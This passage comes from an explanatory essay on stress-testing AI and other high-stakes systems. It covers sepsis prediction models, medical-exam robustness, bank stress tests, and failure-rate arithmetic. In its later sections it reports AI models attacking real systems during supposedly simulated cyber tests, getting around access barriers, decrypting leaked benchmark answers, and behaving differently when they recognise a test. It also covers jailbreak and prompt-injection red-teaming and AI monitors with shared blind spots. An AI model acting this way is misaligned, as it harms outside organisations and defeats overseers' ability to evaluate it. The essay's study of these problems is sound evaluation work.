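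Part of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it had identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients. Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would cause fewer false alarms. That is true, but it doesn't answer the main criticism, because the AUC measures performance across all thresholds.

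Another likely cause was that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the score may rise when the warning is no longer needed.

The Epic model was a logistic regression, a weighted sum that an expert could read fairly easily, but Epic kept the details secret. The Michigan researchers could find the problem without those details because their hospital had both the model's scores and the patients' records, which an individual patient would not have.

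*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that tests of the original model at other hospitals produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could therefore learn little from another hospital's test about how well the model would work on its own patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, like Larkfield's, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The second version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the original at every site.

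The sepsis model still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied a threshold from elsewhere could get far too many alerts or far too few.

The result also depends on how the researchers score the test. The model produces a new prediction every 15 minutes. At Michigan its AUC was 0.82 when the researchers counted each patient once, but 0.72 when they counted every prediction separately. Both figures are correct, but the first is more useful for deciding which patients to put on a watch list, and the second for deciding whether to respond to a particular alert.

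The Michigan study did not automatically trigger any action. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version in August 2025, four years after the study, while more than 100 still used the original.

### Medical questions without the pictures

Larger models can also do well on a standard test for the wrong reasons. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six models on medical exam questions, many of them from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). Each question describes a patient, includes an image such as an X-ray, and offers several possible answers. The researchers changed the questions in various ways and compared the scores. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5:

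| Change to the questions | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image from the NEJM questions | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Remove the image from 175 questions that clinicians agreed need it | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Also shuffle the answers to those 175 questions | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Instead replace their wrong answers with irrelevant ones | 37.7% | 20.0% |
| Swap the image for one that fits a wrong answer (40 questions) | 83.3% | 51.7% |

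Guessing would score 20% on the 175 questions, so the model got 37.7% by using something other than the image. It may have memorised some questions, many of which are online, or learned which answers tend to appear together. The drop to 20% supports this, since replacing the wrong answers removed those clues.

However, the researchers told the models to reply only with an answer, and a good medical student would also guess under those conditions. GPT-4o often refused to answer without the image, as a doctor would want, and scored 3.4%, the lowest of any model. The missing-image results therefore reflect problems with the exam as much as with the models.

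The results with swapped images are more worrying. When Gu and colleagues replaced an image with one that pointed to a different diagnosis, GPT-5 often failed to change its answer correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by about as much as GPT-5's. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret, which could explain part of the drop.

They also found that newer models did better than older ones even under stress, though the gains were modest. AI companies have released much stronger models since, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. The method is still useful because an exam score alone would not have shown any of this.

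Models with similar scores can also have different weaknesses. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max. All four were equally good at recognising urgent cases. But when the researchers introduced contradictions into 40 cases, GPT-5 alone abandoned a correct judgement in five of them. A hospital that tested only how well the models recognised urgent cases would have missed this difference.

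### Bank stress tests and the disclosure dilemma

Stress tests have more effect when failing one has a consequence, as it often does for banks. The regulator writes a scenario, such as a deep recession with a crash in house prices. The regulator, the banks or both then estimate each bank's losses, and the regulator checks whether the bank's capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) stays above a minimum percentage of its risk-weighted assets. Suppose the minimum is 7%, and a bank has £12 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 12%. The bank passes if it loses £4 billion in the scenario, because its ratio falls to 8%, but fails if it loses £6 billion, because its ratio falls to 6%.

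American regulators ran the first big public test of this kind in 2009, during the financial crisis. They examined the 19 largest banks, published each bank's results, and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. The Bank of England also publishes results bank by bank, as in its *Financial Stability Report* (2025). A test can lead to looser rules as well as stricter ones. After its 2025 test, the Bank proposed lowering its benchmark for banks' capital from 14% to 13%, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*.

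Passing a stress test shows only that a system can handle the scenario tested. The Belgian-French bank Dexia passed a European stress test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October. The test had measured whether banks had enough capital to survive a downturn, but Dexia's immediate problem was that other institutions had stopped lending to it.

Regulators also have to decide how much to reveal. The Bank of England sometimes publishes a scenario in advance. *Bank of England reveals Armageddon-style scenario for stress test* (Lyon, 2026) describes one in which world trade fractures, inflation soars and the British economy shrinks sharply. Publishing a scenario lets outsiders judge whether it is severe enough, but banks can prepare for it and neglect others.

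Publishing the regulator's own loss models is riskier. Banks could work out which loans the models treat too leniently and make more of them, and if they all did this, they would be exposed to the same mistake. But if the models stay secret, a bank that does badly cannot check whether the regulator made an error. The Federal Reserve published its scenarios for years while keeping many details of its models private. Banking groups sued over this in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models and inviting comments on them.

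AI testers have the same dilemma. If Larkfield gives the vendor its 5,000 loans from 2007, the vendor can add them to the training data, and the next version will pass without being any more reliable in a new recession. If Larkfield keeps the loans secret, the vendor cannot point out that 300 of the recorded outcomes are wrong.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the type of stress and the pass mark beforehand, keep the cases secret until the test is over, then release them and never reuse them. The tester could also publish a hash of the test file in advance, so the vendor can later confirm that nobody changed the cases after seeing the results. The main drawback is that each test needs new cases, and recessions are too rare to provide many. Secrecy also may not be enough for language models, because some can detect that they are being tested.

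### Britain's plans for AI stress tests

In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to help firms prepare for market shocks caused by automated systems. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, was not confident that the financial system could cope with a major AI incident, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*.

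One concern was herding, in which AI trading systems all react in the same way. Suppose ten firms use similar AI agents that each sell shares when prices fall by 3%. Their combined selling might push prices down by 8%, even though every agent did what its owner wanted. Testing one agent alone would not reveal this, so regulators need to simulate many together.

The committee published the regulators' replies on 16 April. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the Bank rejected the committee's description of its approach as "wait and see" and said it was working with foreign counterparts on simulations of when AI trading agents might herd. The FCA emphasised its contact with firms and a service that lets them experiment with AI.

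By October the Bank was considering AI turmoil as the subject of its next test of the whole financial system, but had not decided, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In November it made a firmer commitment on cyber risk by planning a frontier AI scenario for its 2027 operational resilience test, which will examine how firms respond to disruption and restore their services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that advances in frontier AI were making cyber and operational problems a bigger threat to financial stability. In research by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of responding firms expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

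This test will have less force than a test of banks' capital. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes the programme as exploratory and voluntary, with systemically important firms invited in rotation. The 2026 round covers a disruption at a cloud provider, and the Bank will publish its general findings in summer 2027.

All of these plans would test firms and markets, not how an AI model reaches its decisions. A bank could do well by restoring its payments within two hours of an attack while its credit model kept refusing people because of false records of missed payments. The Treasury Committee listed opaque credit decisions among the risks of AI, but the stress tests it asked for concern market shocks. Larkfield is also far too small to be systemically important, so it would probably never be invited to take part.

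### When a test causes harm

A test can be dangerous if the system can act on the outside world. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

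Cybersecurity tests need realistic conditions, because testing a model on an easy imitation of a network reveals little about what it could do to a real one. But the more realistic the test, the harder it may be for the model to detect that something has gone wrong. Testers therefore cannot rely on the model to keep a test contained. Someone who did not build the test environment should check that it is isolated before the test starts, and someone should watch the test and be able to stop it.

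Larkfield's 800 trees can only return a number, so rerunning old applications is safe. Lending to 1,000 newcomers is riskier, because the 60 who default could get a bad credit record from a loan that Larkfield made partly as an experiment. Larkfield should decide what will happen to those who default before it lends the money.

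## What repeated testing can and cannot prove

Suppose Larkfield's model passes all its stress tests in January. By summer, the vendor may have updated the model, borrowers may have changed, or somebody may have found a way for it to fail that nobody thought of in January. Each is a good reason to test again, but they don't all require the same test.

### When to rerun a test and when to write a new one

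After an update, Larkfield should rerun the January tests unchanged, so that any difference in the results comes from the new version. Engineers call this regression testing. It will not find new weaknesses that the old tests never covered, so a careful developer looks for those too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both steps for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. OpenAI tested the new model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then attacked it with its latest automated red team.

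Sometimes the change is outside the model. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, describe an employer's mental health chatbot. An employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed", a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, another company's service classifies the case as a crisis, and the employer receives a formal report about a moment of stress. Every component might pass its own test. Similarly, if the credit bureau started counting late phone bills as missed payments, Larkfield would refuse more people even though nobody had changed the 800 trees. Larkfield should therefore retest the whole process when any part of it changes, but it can do this only if its suppliers tell it about their changes.

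A change in the world causes distribution shift, meaning that the data a model meets in use differ from the data it learned from. Rerunning the January file can't detect this, because the same trees will give the same 5,000 borrowers the same estimates. Larkfield has to compare the model's estimates for new borrowers with how many of them default, which takes time because someone who borrows in June may not default until the following spring. It can see a change in the applications much sooner. A 30% rise in the average card balance since January would be a good reason to look closely at the model, although it wouldn't show that the estimates are wrong.

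A newly discovered failure needs a new test. In an account of its work on long-running models, OpenAI describes pausing internal use of one model after several incidents and building tests from those failures. Versions that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. This is encouraging because a developer can easily improve a test score without improving anything else.

### How many clean trials a low failure rate takes

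Suppose Larkfield also wants a language model to read applicants' bank statements, and counts it as a failure if the model reports a missed payment that isn't in the statement. Staff check the model's work on 3,000 statements and find no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, but a short calculation gives an upper limit.

If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability that n trials in a row are clean is

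(1 − p)^n

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. To get a limit with 95% confidence, find the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Clean trials, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate |
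|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

Larkfield can therefore conclude that the model invents a missed payment in fewer than 1 in 1,000 statements. If it reads 60,000 statements a year, almost 60 people could still end up in Ruth's position each year. To lower the limit to 1 in 100,000, staff would have to check about 300,000 statements without finding a failure. If they found one, they would have to check about 474,000 in total.

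The same arithmetic applies to published results. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a data-labelling task with a prompt explaining the harm that false labels would do. The model produced no false labels in 20,000 runs, so its failure rate on that task and prompt is probably below 0.015%. Smaller tests can easily miss rare behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated cybersecurity challenges that explicitly ruled out using the internet, and in 2 of 500 runs it attacked outside targets anyway. If 0.4% is the true rate, another 500 runs would have a 13% chance of producing no such attacks.

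For systems that must almost never fail, testing reliability would take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a requirement that software such as flight controls have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing in ten hours. A system that only just met it would run for over a million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

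Testing would still take too long if programmers fixed each bug as it appeared. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after its programmers had removed one bug, and on less than 0.1% after they had removed six. Butler and Finelli extended the trend and estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. The last bug would cause failures so rarely that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

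Butler and Finelli do allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. Larkfield's 800 trees are a bit like this, since a computer can score a million invented applications in an afternoon. But Butler and Finelli point out that somebody also has to determine whether each answer is right. It is easy to check whether changing the hour of application changes the decision, but finding out whether people repay takes a long time.

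Road testing of self-driving cars has the same problem. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The rule of three gives the lower end. The United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles at the time, so a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Any major change to the software during that time would raise doubts about whether the earlier miles still counted.

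Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, suggested counting crashes, which are much more common than deaths. About a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each, could then be enough to show with 95% confidence that a fleet matches human drivers. Bishop argues that seat belts and airbags will still protect people in driverless cars. The shortcut is sensible as long as driverless cars don't have fewer but deadlier crashes. Larkfield could do something similar by counting every misread payment, including those too small to affect a decision.

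A later message on the same list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car except its mileage. Carmakers take precautions when they build a car, so test drives add to confidence that already exists. But the final confidence then depends heavily on the initial confidence, as the message also acknowledges. Suppose Larkfield's head of risk thinks the statement reader fails either once in 1,000 statements or once in a million. After the same 3,000 clean trials, someone who began 90% sure of the lower rate should give the higher rate a chance of about 0.5%, while someone who began 90% sure of the higher rate should still give it 31%.

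### Passing once and passing every time

Repetition can make a bad system more likely to get through. Suppose a model is unacceptable but has a 10% chance of passing any one test. If it needs to pass only one of ten independent tries, its chance of approval is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

If it has to pass all ten of those same tests, its chance is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion.

A vendor can end up using the first rule by accident, though nobody would openly choose it. If the vendor retrains the model with a new random seed after each failure and sends Larkfield the first version that passes, the pass is weak evidence. Larkfield should ask how many versions failed before that one.

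Requiring a pass every time can also reject a good model. One with a 95% chance of passing each test would fail at least one of ten about 40% of the time. If Larkfield required eight passes out of ten, the good model would pass 99% of the time and the bad one less than once in two million. For an ordinary quality check, this is probably the best of the three rules.

An attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. In OpenAI's test of jailbreaks in long conversations, an attacker therefore gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, similarly allowed 15 attempts per scenario at planting malicious instructions in material that Astra would read. The attackers' estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol, and both rates would have been lower with only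 one attempt per scenario.

This arithmetic requires independent tries. Running the same file through the 800 trees ten times counts as one try, because the trees always give the same answer. A language model may answer differently each time, so repeating a prompt shows how consistent the model is on that prompt. Testing how it handles other cases requires new prompts.

### Checks with the same blind spot

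Using several kinds of check seems safer than repeating one. Suppose Larkfield has an accuracy test, a red team and an outside audit, and each misses 10% of faults. If they miss faults independently, all three miss only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1% of them. Now suppose that 5% of faults are invisible to all three checks, and that each check independently misses 10% of the rest. Together they miss

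0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

or 5.1%, about fifty times as many. Adding a fourth check with the same blind spot would hardly help, because the total would still be just over 5%. A check that could catch half of the invisible faults would bring it down to about 2.5%, even if that check were fairly crude.

Larkfield's three checks could well have such a blind spot. If they all use the credit bureau's records, none can detect a missed payment that was recorded in error. Comparing 500 recorded missed payments with the borrowers' own bank statements could reveal errors like the one in Ruth's file.

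Software engineers once hoped to get around this by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in a million runs and fail independently, at least two fail together only about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence on 27 versions of one program, using a million inputs. As Butler and Finelli recount, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later experiments confirmed the result.

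More testing may not reveal that two versions of a program can fail together. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in 10 million hours. Someone could test the system for a century, probably see no joint failure, and conclude that it was hundreds of times more reliable than it was.

AI developers have a new version of this problem because they use AI models to check other models. OpenAI used its older model GPT-5.4 Thinking to search Astra's written reasoning for signs that Astra was adjusting its behaviour to the graders. Models from the same developer may well overlook the same things, though nobody has published a figure for how often that happened here. Outside testers such as Apollo make a shared blind spot less likely, particularly if they use different methods and models.

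### How a test wears out

A test also loses value as people use it. Its questions and answers can leak into a later model's training data, so that the model memorizes them. A model that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this problem in BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information online. Answers to its questions had spread through academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. In some cases, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

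The leaks had little effect on the score. In a correction to the system card, Anthropic lowered the model's best result from 86.81% to 86.57% after flagging 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. With the leaks blocked, the model still solved eight of them. Without the investigation, nobody would have known how much the leaks had raised the score.

A test becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose between models, even if none of its cases leak. Suppose a vendor trains 20 versions of a model that each misjudge 10% of applicants, but not the same applicants. It tests them all on the same 400 cases and keeps the best. By luck alone, the winner will typically appear to misjudge only about 7%. The vendor reports that score honestly, but the model will do worse on new applicants. The vendor could get a fair estimate by testing the winner once on cases that weren't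 used to choose it.

OpenAI took a similar precaution with Astra. It built several tests after training had finished, so it could not have trained Astra to pass them. One test measured how the model reacted to barriers such as an "access denied" message during office work. Astra tried to get around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks came from an attacking model that the company had kept out of training.

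This conflicts with regression testing, which reuses the same cases. Larkfield could keep one fixed set of applications for comparing versions and buy new ones each year to estimate how well the current version works. If the vendor's score improved on the fixed set but not on the new cases, Larkfield would have good reason to suspect that the vendor was tuning to the fixed set.

### Models that recognise a test

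Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, is a harder problem. The rule of three assumes that tests are a fair sample of the situations a model will meet in use. If a model behaves differently when it notices a test, the rule limits only its failure rate in tests, and the rate in ordinary use could be much higher.

Suppose a model completes 300,000 trials without a failure, but it recognised 40% of them as tests and behaved better in those than it otherwise would have. Only the other 180,000 trials count, which raises the upper limit on its failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 60,000, a tolerable increase. But if the model recognised every test, the 300,000 trials would show nothing about how it behaves when it does not think it is being tested, and running another 300,000 would not help. The trials it fails to recognise may also be unrepresentative, for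 example because they are the least dangerous.

Models could already recognise some tests in early 2025. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet read transcripts, identified tests of its alignment and often understood their exact purpose. In October, Fortune (2025) reported that, according to its system card, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was being tested. Longterm Wiki's *Evaluation Awareness* gives Sonnet 4.5's detection rate as 58%, compared with 22% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.1.

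Testers now look for evaluation awareness both in a model's written reasoning and in its internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a figure based on activations. So does *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2. The figures for OpenAI's models come from the Astra system card.

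| Model | What testers counted | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs that the model considered it might be in a test | About 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal signs that awareness of a test shaped a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | The same | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same | 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | Written remarks about being in a test, in Apollo's scenarios | 27.7% |
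| GPT-6 Astra, same reasoning effort | The same | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort | The same | 50.6% |

The two companies' measures differ too much to compare, but in each company's figures the newest model has the highest rate. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

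*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones by reading a model's activations. This worked in all six models it examined, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. That is clearly better than guessing but weaker evidence than the rates in the table, since the classifier might be detecting a difference in style that the model never uses.

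Because Apollo had only three days with Astra and rates of awareness were high, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

A model could recognise every test and still behave as it always does. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic measures how often Mythos 5.2 recognises a test but gives almost no estimate of how much recognising it changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

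*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for.

When the researchers then changed the instructions, telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it the true purpose of the evaluation and telling it a false one both changed the rate substantially, in opposite directions. This suggests that what a model infers about the testers' aims matters more than its awareness of the test.

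An informal experiment on newer models fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The added line revealed the purpose of the test as well as its existence. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, using one task, and calls it very tentative, but Fable 5.2's drop is too large to ignore.

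Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated challenges, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet. It often considered whether the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it rightly believes that nothing is real, the result is much less alarming. But models from other companies have wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model's belief that it is in a test does little to protect other people.

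### Realistic tests and evidence from real use

One response is to make tests harder to recognise. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to its last step, and had Astra carry on from there while another model imitated the software tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received no flags for actions that were part of a wider plan against its users' wishes. By the rule of three, the rate of this second kind of flag on similar tasks is probably below 1 in 18,000, which would still allow for about 55 in a million tasks.

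These simulations are good but imperfect. When another model had to choose which of two versions was real, it picked the simulation 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, while the models in the original conversations did so in 0.76%. Some of that gap may come from Astra being a different model. Tool errors and files that change unexpectedly can also raise suspicion, according to a comment on *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, even though both happen in real work.

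OpenAI also compared the two models only on tasks where neither had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that the improvement came from Astra openly recognizing tests. It doesn't rule out that Astra recognized tests without saying so in its reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in that reasoning.

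Testers can measure the effect of evaluation awareness directly by running each task twice, once with a clue that it is a test and once without, as peralice did. If the results match, evaluation awareness matters less. The comparison is cheap for a developer to run, but a model that had already recognised the version without the clue as a test would behave the same way both times, and the testers could mistake this for honesty.

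Evidence from real use avoids most of these difficulties because the model has less reason to suspect that it is being tested. However, OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get this evidence because users' conversations are private. This leaves the best evidence about a model with its developer, which also has the strongest interest in interpreting it favourably. Real use also produces evidence only after people have started to rely on the system. For example, OpenAI could build tests from its long-running model's failures because they had already happened while the model was working for OpenAI's own staff.

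## Whether passing tests can replace understanding

Suppose Larkfield overcame these difficulties and had excellent test results for its model, backed by years of real loans. Nobody there would understand the 800 trees any better. Some philosophers think that good enough results would make this unimportant. Others think people can't trust a system unless they also know something about how it reaches its decisions. The two sides disagree partly because they use the word "trust" differently.

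### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work. Someone who sits on a stool relies on it to hold their weight. If it collapses, they will be annoyed but won't feel betrayed, because a stool has no intentions towards them. The philosopher Annette Baier used this difference to distinguish reliance from trust, which can be betrayed. Trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing being trusted, so people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it or distrust one that does.

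Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, use "trust" for AI anyway, because people tend to attribute intentions to it. By their definition, a person trusts a model if they believe it will keep a particular "contract" and accept the risk that it won't. The contract might be to predict the default rate to within one percentage point, or not to discriminate by race. A model is trustworthy for a given contract if it can keep it. Larkfield's model could therefore be trustworthy for predicting the overall default rate but not for judging self-employed people.

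Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose Larkfield's head of risk trusts the model because the vendor's software looks polished. The model may well be good, since a vendor that can afford good designers can probably afford good engineers. But the trust is unwarranted, because it would remain if the model got worse. Jacovi and colleagues suggest testing for this by measuring how much people trust a model, changing the model's quality, and measuring trust again. If the vendor swapped in a version with twice as many errors and the head of risk felt just as confident, that confidence would not depend on the model's quality.

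Warranted trust can come from understanding a model's reasoning and finding it sensible, which Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. For extrinsic trust to be warranted, the test cases have to resemble future cases, and the evaluation has to measure what the model is trusted to do. All sides of the debate accept that extrinsic trust can be warranted, but they disagree about whether it is enough for high-stakes decisions.

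### London's argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine it often is enough:

1. Doctors rightly use treatments that work in careful trials, even when nobody knows why they work.
2. Theories about why a treatment should work are often wrong, and doctors who relied on them have harmed patients.
3. So where people understand the causes poorly, test results are a better guide than explanations.
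4. A less accurate diagnostic tool leads to missed illnesses and unnecessary procedures.
5. So hospitals should not prefer a less accurate tool just because it is easier to explain.

The history of medicine is good evidence for the first two premises. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies on the plausible theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to help. They had higher rates of cancer and death than people who did not take the supplements.

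London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is some assurance that other benefits make up for the lost accuracy. This objection is weaker where a readable model is about as accurate as an opaque one, which Rudin thinks is usual for data in tables. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard also defend readable models against London's charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022).

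London's argument is limited, and accepts that engineers should be able to explain a bridge because they understand what holds it up. For medical AI, London wants regulators to restrict each tool to the tasks it has been tested on, and hospitals to compare it with existing care in forward-looking trials before adopting it and to keep checking it afterwards. Many products that companies describe as validated, possibly including the first Epic sepsis model, would not meet that standard.

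In a well-known example that tests the argument, a neural network learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the network to decide who could safely go home might have killed some asthmatic patients. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who get the usual care, and that the mistake would be using it to answer a different question.

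That reply is right, but the network's prediction about asthma would raise its score on an accuracy test that used the same hospital's records. Somebody still has to notice the asthma rule and ask where it came from, and reading the model is one of the easier ways to find it.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give a more general theory of why people can be justified in believing an opaque system's output. Their theory, computational reliabilism, applies an older idea in philosophy, that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People are justified in believing what they see, even if they know no optics. Similarly, if a system for calculating chemotherapy doses is reliable, doctors are justified in believing that the dose it gives is right, even though they cannot follow the calculation.

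They also argue that transparency only moves the problem. If a second program explains the first, doctors need a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanations like SHAP, but not to a three-rule model that a person can read directly, because no second program is involved.

The theory needs a way to identify reliable systems. Durán and Jongsma list checks against known solutions and real data, tests of whether results depend on arbitrary features of the model, a history of successful use, and expert knowledge. Durán (2025) later adds in *Beyond transparency* that a reliable system must tend to be right across an appropriate range of cases, including new ones, so a track record is not enough.

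One of Durán's examples is a neural network that two researchers trained in 2016 to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. It used about 1,850 ID photos and reached an AUC of 0.954. Durán argues that nobody would be justified in believing that someone is a criminal because this network classified them as one. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social circumstances, which a face does not show. Durán therefore holds that a system's reliability also depends on whether it fits established knowledge and withstands criticism from experts and the public.

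This makes the theory much more plausible, but it also makes it depend on some transparency again. Durán could dismiss the network because everybody knew it used only faces. If its makers had disclosed only its AUC, critics would have had much less basis for objecting. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, noticed a similar tension in the original article, which presents reliability as an alternative to transparency but in one place calls transparency necessary.

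In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) maintain that their theory is a real alternative, that trust comes in degrees, and that their list of indicators is open to additions. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a system's reliability as giving people "defeasible reasons", which later evidence can overturn, and counts stress-testing among the practices that support reliability. This seems a sensible way to treat test results. But the theory does not specify how to weigh the indicators, so two careful people could disagree about whether the same system is reliable.

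Hatherley (2025) argues in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that a system might outperform doctors across the whole population but do worse than them for patients with a particular disease, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over the other. Larkfield could likewise call its model reliable because of its overall accuracy, while Ruth pointed to the error for self-employed people.

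Even a reliable prediction does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects an increased risk of sepsis in a premature baby. For safety, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can completely believe the prediction. Durán and Jongsma conclude that justified belief is necessary but not sufficient for justified action.

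### Why a good record may not be enough for trust

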